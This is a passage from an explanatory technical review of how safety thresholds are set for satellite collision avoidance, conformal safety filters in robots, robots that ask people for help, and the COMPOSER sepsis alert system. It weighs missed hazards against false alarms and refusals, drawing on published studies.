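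Morris and colleagues applied the formula to three satellites, using tracking data from 2021 to 2024, the 1-in-10,000 threshold and a decision made one day ahead. The threshold would have caught 71% of direct hits for the first satellite, 70% for the second and only 39% for the third. For the first satellite, adding up the computed probabilities before and after manoeuvres would have given a risk reduction of 91%. These figures cover only tracked objects, and the threshold would also miss hits from untracked debris.

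### NASA's defence of the usual threshold

Hejduk and colleagues, who worked on NASA's collision avoidance programme, accept that a diluted probability doesn't show that a satellite is safe. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but nobody has evidence that they are far apart. They still recommend treating a diluted probability like any other, because they think an operator should need good evidence of danger before moving a satellite.

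They also argue that operators already accept a much larger risk from debris that nobody can track. By Hejduk and Snow's estimate, about 92% of the objects in low orbit that could destroy a satellite are untracked. It would be inconsistent, they say, to demand large manoeuvres when the data is poor while accepting the risk from objects with no data at all. But operators can reduce the risk from poorly tracked objects, and whether that is worth doing depends on how many manoeuvres it takes, not on the size of the risk they can't avoid.

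Hejduk and Snow counted them using NASA's records from October 2018 to December 2023. They compared the usual threshold with two alternatives. One reduces the tracking error in the calculation until the probability reaches its maximum, then compares that maximum with the threshold. In the example above, an operator with a 1-kilometre error would get a maximum of 1.5 in 10,000 and move the satellite. The other, which Balch and colleagues suggested, takes the region where each satellite might plausibly be and requires a manoeuvre whenever the two regions overlap.

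| Rule, applied one day ahead | Manoeuvres per satellite per year, 600–800 km | Manoeuvres per satellite per year, 350–500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Computed probability above 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Maximum probability above 1 in 10,000 | 2.3 | 11.4 |
| Regions of plausible positions overlap | 78 | 247 |

The overlap rule would require a manoeuvre most working days in the lower orbits, and Hejduk and Snow think operators couldn't manoeuvre that often. The maximum-probability rule requires far fewer manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues rejected it in an earlier paper because they expected a new radar to multiply the number of known objects, but by 2024 Hejduk and Snow thought missions could probably handle the extra manoeuvres. However, the rule assumes that better tracking would leave the predicted miss distance unchanged, which it seldom does, so the rule's "maximum" is not a true upper limit.

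Hejduk and Snow also warn against adding caution at every stage of a decision, because "one loses any sense of how conservative the final result becomes". The even split of risk over 50 steps is a small example, since the engineer asked for a 1% risk and might have got 0.02% without knowing it.

### Two ways to count success

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides measuring different things. An operator can use the computed probability to work out how many manoeuvres it takes to avoid one collision. With a tracking error of 10 kilometres, the example in the table implies about two million. The catch rate is the share of real collisions the rule would prevent. A rule can require few manoeuvres per avoided collision and still prevent only a small share of collisions.

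Even the first measure is trustworthy only if the computed probabilities match how often collisions happen. Morris and colleagues show that the standard calculation assumes every possible miss is equally likely before anyone looks at the tracking data, and nobody has established that real encounters follow this pattern. Collisions are so rare that counting them doesn't help much, so they added up the computed probabilities for two satellites and compared the totals with a model of orbital debris. The total roughly agreed with the model for one satellite and was much higher than the model's estimate for the other. This is some evidence against the idea that the standard calculation always understates the total risk, but the debris model could also be wrong.

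Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) proposed a different calculation in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*. They simulated two satellites that would only just collide, passing 1.99 units apart when anything under 2 was a collision. As the measurements got noisier, the standard method gave increasing confidence that the satellites would miss. Their method, which uses a confidence distribution, wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only 5% of the time, however noisy the data. In one example with a measured distance of 5 units and an error of 2.5, it gave 22% confidence in a collision, compared with about 5% from the standard method.

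Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that this method could also be misleading. They gave the example of a claim that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. When the true distance was 2, the method often gave this false claim high confidence. They conceded that satellite navigators need to know only whether the distance is below a single limit, and for that question the method is reliable. The dispute therefore matters more to statisticians than to satellite operators.

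Morris and colleagues consider a related test that starts by assuming a direct hit. The operator leaves the satellite alone only if the tracking data would be very surprising under that assumption. If the cutoff is a 1 in 10,000 chance, the test catches 99.99% of direct hits, whatever the tracking error. With an error of 1 kilometre, it would require a manoeuvre for any predicted miss under about 4.3 kilometres.

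Early NASA estimates suggest that this test would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as the usual threshold. A version that catches 90% of direct hits would still catch a larger share than the usual threshold did for any of the three satellites. Morris and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote NASA's earlier defence, think that a known catch rate could be worth the extra manoeuvres, especially for large fleets that steer themselves. This seems right, since such fleets have the most collisions to prevent and are disrupted least by each false alarm.

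### When the assumed distribution is wrong

A chance constraint is only as accurate as the probability distribution it assumes, and errors in that distribution have the largest proportional effect on small risks. Suppose the robot's position error has a standard deviation of 0.7 metres instead of the assumed 0.5. The 0.82-metre margin, meant to give a 5% risk, then gives 12%. The 1.55-metre margin, meant to give 0.1%, gives about 1.4%, or 14 times the intended risk.

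Satellite operators face this problem when others overstate the accuracy of their predictions. SpaceX complains that some operators publish "overly optimistic" error estimates. If an operator reports an error of 100 metres when it is really 350, the calculated collision risk for a predicted miss of 500 metres is 2 in 100 million. With the correct error, the risk is 1.5 in 10,000, thousands of times higher. A stricter threshold would not help, because the reported risk is below even SpaceX's threshold.

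Recent work in robotics tries to measure such errors directly. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) run planned movements on the real robot and record how far it strays from the path its model predicted. They calculate a margin from these records and enlarge every obstacle by it. Any ordinary planner can then find a route, and in their tests, robots completed substantially more tasks than when the planner relied on the model alone. The method doesn't need an accurate model, but it needs test runs on tasks drawn from the same distribution as the robot's future work.

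A robot can also improve its estimates while it works. The drone that Vahs and colleagues tested starts cautiously because the distance to the load hanging below it is uncertain. As it measures its own movements, it narrows the range of likely distances and begins to take shortcuts. A worst-case controller would keep allowing for every distance in the original range. But the probability guarantee holds only if the drone's estimates match the true distribution. The researchers acknowledge that these estimates are approximate, so the real risk may occasionally exceed the stated limit.

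## Conformal prediction in robot safety filters and sepsis alerts

A chance constraint depends on a probability distribution, which engineers often can't write down for a robot that relies on a camera. Conformal prediction doesn't need one. The engineer collects past examples of the hazard, called a calibration set, and uses them to set a threshold so that the system misses at most a chosen share of new hazards. The new hazards must resemble those in the calibration set, but the engineer doesn't need to know how likely each kind is.

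### Setting a threshold from 598 hazards

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, applied this method to a simulated ball that a planning program steers through a maze. A classifier gives each proposed action a danger score, and a safety filter refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold. To limit misses to 2% of hazards, they followed these steps:

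1. Train the classifier, then make no further changes to it.
2. Collect hazards that the classifier has not seen. They took one from each of 598 recorded runs.
3. Score these hazards and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The lowest scores belong to the hazards that look safest to the classifier.
4. Multiply the allowed miss rate by the number of hazards plus one, and round down. Here, 0.02 × 599 is 11.98, which gives 11.
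5. Use the 11th smallest score as the threshold.

The filter misses a new hazard only if its score is below the 11th smallest score among the other 598 hazards, which would put it among the lowest 11 of all 599. If the new hazard comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places, so the probability of a miss is 11/599, or 1.8%.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. Even a classifier that assigned scores at random would miss only 1.8% of hazards, but it would also refuse about 98% of safe actions. The guarantee limits missed hazards but sets no limit on how many safe actions are refused.

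The argument depends on a condition called exchangeability, which holds if the same process produces the old and new hazards independently of one another. It fails if the robot's surroundings change, or if the engineer adjusts the classifier after looking at the calibration set.

The 1.8% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives a formula for how much the real miss rate varies between sets. For nine in ten sets of 598 hazards, it would be between about 1.0% and 2.8%, and for about one in three it would be above 2%. To be 99% sure of staying below 2%, the engineer has to use the fifth smallest score instead of the 11th, which makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

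### Same miss rate, half the refusals

The maze is U-shaped, and a block sits in a random place in each run. The robot's own sensors measure the ball's position and speed, but the block appears only in the camera images. An action consists of five pushes, and if the filter rejects it, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking afterwards.

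The planner uses a world model, a neural network that compresses what the robot senses into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. Mootz and colleagues compared three filters, each using a different list. The planner-based filter uses the planner's own list, which the network learned without safety information. The jointly trained filter uses a list learned for both planning and safety. The safety-trained filter uses a list from a separate network trained only to distinguish hazards from safe actions.

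| | No filter | Planner-based | Jointly trained | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | – | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Safe actions refused | – | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 72% | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in contact with a wall or the block | 48% | About 4% | About 1% | About 7% |

The first two rows come from recorded random actions, and the other two from runs with the planner in control. The goal figures leave out runs in which the block cut the ball off from its goal.

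With the safety-trained filter, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer contacts. In 61% of runs with the planner-based filter, the ball touched nothing but had not reached its goal after 60 actions. The safety-trained filter allowed more contacts than the other two, mostly with walls, but the difference between 4% and 7% is only about five of 150 runs. In the runs with the planner, the safety-trained filter also used a somewhat more cautious classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions in the recorded data.

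### Why a filter that can't see the difference must refuse both

Suppose two scenes have the same ball, speed and proposed action, but the block is in the ball's path in only one of them. If the network produces the same list of numbers for both scenes, the classifier gives both the same score, and the filter accepts the action in both or refuses it in both, whatever the threshold. A filter that catches the hazard therefore has to refuse the safe action too. A better classifier can't change this, because its input would still be the same for both scenes.

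Mootz and colleagues built 600 such pairs of scenes. The planner-based filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The camera images showed the block, but the planner's network had discarded that information. The safety-trained filter gave the right answer for both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of refusals for a set of recorded actions. The researchers grouped actions that had similar lists and similar pushes. If a filter makes one decision per group and must not miss any recorded hazard, it has to refuse every group that contains one, including the safe actions in that group. It would have to refuse 96–97% of safe actions with the planner's list, but 44–46% with the safety-trained one.

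These minimums are much higher than the 30% and 16% in the table because a real classifier can distinguish actions within a group, and because the real filters could miss 2% of hazards. They also depend on how finely the researchers divide the data, and fell to 84–86% and 37% with twice as many groups. The minimums are useful for ranking designs before anyone builds a filter, but they don't predict how often a filter will refuse.

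A real robot arm had the same problem in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The researchers calibrated two filters on 50 spills, with an allowed miss rate of 12%. One filter used only a camera, which couldn't show whether the bottle was full, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper.

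In 50 trials with a full bottle, each filter let seven spills through (14%). With an empty bottle, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of the harmless pours, while the camera-only filter allowed 18%. The camera-only filter allowed nearly the same share of pours whether the bottle was full or empty, as we would expect if it couldn't distinguish the two.

### What a lower miss rate costs

Mootz and colleagues repeated the calibration with other allowed miss rates. The table gives the share of safe actions that each filter refused.

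| Allowed miss rate | Planner-based | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 56% | 25% |
| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

Cutting the allowed miss rate from 2% to 0.2% more than doubles the share of safe actions that the planner-based filter refuses, to two-thirds. But the safety-trained filter at 0.2% refuses slightly fewer safe actions than the planner-based filter does at 2%. Better perception can therefore reduce the miss rate tenfold without more refusals, which changing the threshold alone could not do.

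Giving the classifier more information isn't enough by itself. The same small classifier, when given the exact position of the block, refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% level, more than the safety-trained filter refused using camera images. The separate network had probably learned to encode the information in a form a small classifier could use.

### A good average can hide a dangerous group

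The planner-based filter missed 1.8% of all hazards, but 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the block. The guarantee still held because it applies to the miss rate over all hazards, and most hazards in the maze involved walls. Given these two miss rates, block hazards made up at most about 12% of the total. This may also explain why the two filters perform equally well when the allowed miss rate is 20%, since a filter could then miss every block hazard and stay within the limit.

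Someone who relies on the 2% figure could therefore be badly misled about the obstacles they care about most. The average miss rate would also rise in a more cluttered maze. If half of all hazards came from blocks, the planner-based filter would miss more than 7% of them. The guarantee would no longer apply, because the new hazards would not resemble those in the calibration set.

An engineer can calibrate each group separately, so that the 2% limit applies to block hazards as well as to the average. This requires at least 49 recorded block hazards, and somebody has to think of the group beforehand. The planner-based filter still can't tell when a block is ahead, so it would have to use the stricter threshold everywhere and refuse even more safe actions. The safety-trained filter would need only a small adjustment, because it missed 2.9% of block hazards.

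### Rare failures and new behaviour

Conformal calibration needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards to guarantee a miss rate of δ. That is 49 hazards for a rate of 2%, but 999,999 for one in a million. With 598 hazards, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1 in 599. Satellite operators can use a threshold of 3 in 10 million because they assume a bell curve instead of relying on recorded collisions, which are far too few to calibrate a threshold that low.

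The 2% limit applies to each hazard, so the failure rate over a whole trip depends on how often the machine encounters hazards. If one proposed action in 20,000 were a hazard and the filter missed 2% of those, it would let through one hazard per million actions. In the maze, however, about 17% of the recorded random actions were hazards. At that rate, the same filter would let through about one hazard in every five runs of 60 actions.

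The guarantee also does not strictly cover the planner, because the calibration hazards in the maze came from random actions. The planner picks actions that bring the ball closer to its goal, and those may take it close to obstacles more often than random pushes do. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to the planner for future work. The low contact rates with the planner are encouraging, but they are test results from one maze.

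A filter can also change the situations a robot encounters. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that switching to a safe controller at a new threshold may lead the robot into states that were rare in the calibration data. They propose a second round of calibration, in which the engineer fixes the threshold, runs the complete system from new starting points and records how close each run comes to failure. This gives a guarantee for whole runs of the deployed system, but the engineer has to repeat the tests after changing the controller, the filter or the setting.

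### Changing the threshold during use

Another way to deal with changing conditions is to let the threshold respond to mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple rule for this. After each prediction, the method updates its working error rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here α is the error rate the engineer wants, αₜ is the working rate, meaning the error rate the method currently targets, γ is the step size, and eₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, an error lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points and a correct prediction raises it by 0.05. Nine correct predictions cancel one error, so the working rate stays level only if one prediction in ten is wrong.

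The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. If the working rate falls below zero, the method treats every outcome as plausible, so it can't make an error and the rate rises again. The working rate therefore stays between about 0 and 1, and the total number of errors can't drift far from the target. A safety filter that treats every outcome as plausible refuses every action it checks, so the guarantee can hold in the worst conditions only because the filter may become extremely conservative.

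It can also take a long time to become useful. With these settings and a starting rate of 10%, the average error rate after T predictions is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target. After 1,000 predictions, the average could still be 28% instead of 10%, and it is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000. A larger step size shortens this period but makes the threshold swing more between strict and lax.

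Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai built a robot filter on this rule in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026). At each step, the filter predicts how safe the next state will be, then compares that prediction with its estimate of the state's safety once the robot reaches it. If its predictions have overestimated safety, it requires a larger safety margin for the robot to continue its task. In two simulations, it led to fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in situations unlike the training data.

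Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee because it limits the average error rate but does not rule out any single error. The filter also measures its errors against its own learned estimate of safety, which could be wrong. It becomes more careful in response to early violations. That is acceptable if a violation means the robot came closer to a wall than expected, but not if it means the robot hit somebody.

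Later work has improved the method without removing this limitation. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adapts sooner after a change, but its guarantee still holds only over the long run. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much requiring a long-run rate increases prediction error. A long-run average can also hide a dangerous group, as the 2% limit did in the maze.

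### Robots that ask a person

A robot that is unsure can ask somebody instead of stopping. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) developed KnowNo, a method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal, the robot needs to find out which one they mean.

KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. Conformal calibration on about 400 past scenarios with known answers sets the probability below which the robot can rule out an option. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

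The method guarantees that the robot will complete at least a chosen share of tasks. For jobs with several steps, the researchers score each past job by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. Calibrating on those scores limits the error rate for the whole job, so they don't have to split the allowed risk between steps. Kim and colleagues later calibrated their pouring robot similarly, on whole movements.

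In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. This is consistent with a robot that has an independent 58% chance of asking at each of three steps, which would ask at least once in about 93% of jobs. Somebody would need to be nearby for almost every job, even though the robot acts alone at about four steps in ten.

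A simpler method that Ren and colleagues tested asked for help at 72% of steps and in every trial, and succeeded about as often as KnowNo. KnowNo therefore removed less than half of the questions. As with the maze filters, a weaker model met the same guarantee by interrupting more often. In a kitchen task, GPT-3.5 reached the same 85% target for choosing the right action as Google's PaLM 2, but needed help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

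The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. In the kitchen test, the robot with PaLM 2 chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

The guarantee depends on the person always answering correctly. The experiments used a helper who always did, so they didn't test how a tired or impatient person would respond. Suppose the helper in the food-sorting test chose wrongly 10% of the time, and each wrong answer spoiled the job. The job had three steps, and the robot asked for help at 58% of them, so the success rate would fall from 74% to about 62%, well below the promised 75%.

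People might answer KnowNo's questions more carefully than coding agent users answer permission prompts. They have to choose between options, so they can't just click "approve", and they usually care about the answer, such as which bowl goes in the microwave. But nearly every job would include at least one question, so they could still get tired of answering.

### A sepsis alert that declines to judge

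Conformal prediction has also been used in the care of hospital patients. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early. Researchers at the University of California San Diego developed COMPOSER, a program that uses vital signs, laboratory results and medical history to predict sepsis several hours ahead.

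*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a program that keeps two collections of past cases, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without it. If a new patient's data does not resemble either collection closely enough, perhaps because many test results are missing, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and raises no alert. Otherwise, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis.

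Using two collections let the researchers control how often the program declined to judge each group, which is a form of group-level calibration. It declined about 20% of the time for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had all their data rejected in the period when an alert would have been useful.

According to Huriot and colleagues, an earlier robot filter called UNISafe treats unfamiliar situations as failures to avoid, which can keep the robot out of safe places. COMPOSER instead raises no alert in unfamiliar cases, so it becomes less conservative when uncertainty is high. This makes sense if doctors and nurses are already watching for sepsis, but they might wrongly take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case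 differently from a low-risk one.

COMPOSER's conformal step determines which patients the program will assess. The researchers set the alert threshold separately, to catch 80% of sepsis cases in past data, so the conformal step also doesn't guarantee that COMPOSER will catch a certain share of cases.

COMPOSER reportedly reduced false alarms by 77–85% compared with simpler models. In intensive care at one hospital, false alarms fell from 0.296 to 0.043 per patient-hour, but the share of alerts that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If both figures were based on the same alerts, correct alerts must have fallen almost as steeply as false ones. The alerts were probably counted differently for each figure, so it is hard to say how much more trustworthy a single alert became.

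### Did COMPOSER save lives?

Two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients treated before then with 1,152 treated in the five months after. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. The researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, a difference of about 22 patients.

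Less than half of that difference is a fall from the earlier death rate of 10.3%. The rest comes from a statistical model's estimate that the rate would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. A rise was plausible, because the later period was mostly winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But nobody randomly assigned patients or departments to the program, and the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

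Other sepsis alerts have had similar results. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a combined analysis of 22 studies in which alerts in emergency departments were associated with a 19% lower risk of death, compared with 17% for COMPOSER. The benefit in San Diego may therefore have come from having a sepsis alert at all, not from the conformal step. Few studies could settle this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts and found that only three had measured real-world clinical outcomes.

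### Did people keep using these systems?

None of the robot experiments above measured whether an operator would leave the filter on. The closest evidence comes from San Diego, where Boussina and colleagues report that nurses closed only 5.9% of COMPOSER's alerts without giving a response, and that their responses stayed consistent over the five months. In more than half of cases, the nurses chose "Will notify MD immediately". Only about one in five COMPOSER alerts was correct in earlier tests, yet the nurses' behavior was very different from that at the Alabama hospital, where prescribers overrode nearly 99% of allergy warnings.

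The low number of alerts probably helped. COMPOSER produced about 235 a month across both departments, or fewer than two per nurse, whereas the monitors in San Francisco sounded 187 times a day for each occupied bed. Conformal prediction was only one reason the number was low. The alert appeared only when a nurse opened the patient's record, and it did not appear for patients already receiving sepsis treatment or for 8 to 12 hours after a response. The hospital had also surveyed and trained the nurses, and physicians had checked the alerts before any nurse saw one.

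The study had no comparison group of nurses with a noisier alert, so it can't show that fewer false alarms kept them responding. Clicking a response also doesn't prove that a nurse thought about the patient, though patients did get antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. Five months is also a short time, given that overrides in one of the allergy-warning studies took five years to rise to 73%.

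Many hospitals still have much noisier alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, on 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems. The model produced a great many alerts, few of which were correct. Its accuracy varied widely between institutions, so a threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another.

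*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of COMPOSER that adds a language model. When a patient's risk score is close to the threshold, the language model reads doctors' and nurses' notes for signs of sepsis and of other conditions that resemble it. In a six-week test on 754 emergency visits, both versions caught 70.8% of sepsis cases, but the new one raised about 75% fewer false alarms, and 58% of its alerts were correct, up from 25%.

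Many of the remaining false alarms may also have been useful. Two clinicians reviewed 50 patients who had triggered an alert but did not have sepsis, and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The improvement came from better information rather than from accepting more misses, as it did with the safety-trained filter in the maze.

These results measure accuracy, not how nurses responded. Because the two versions catch the same share of cases but differ about fourfold in false alarms, comparing them would be a good test of whether false alarms drive people to ignore a system. A hospital could randomly assign the old version to some shifts and the new one to others, then count how many correct alerts nurses closed without responding.
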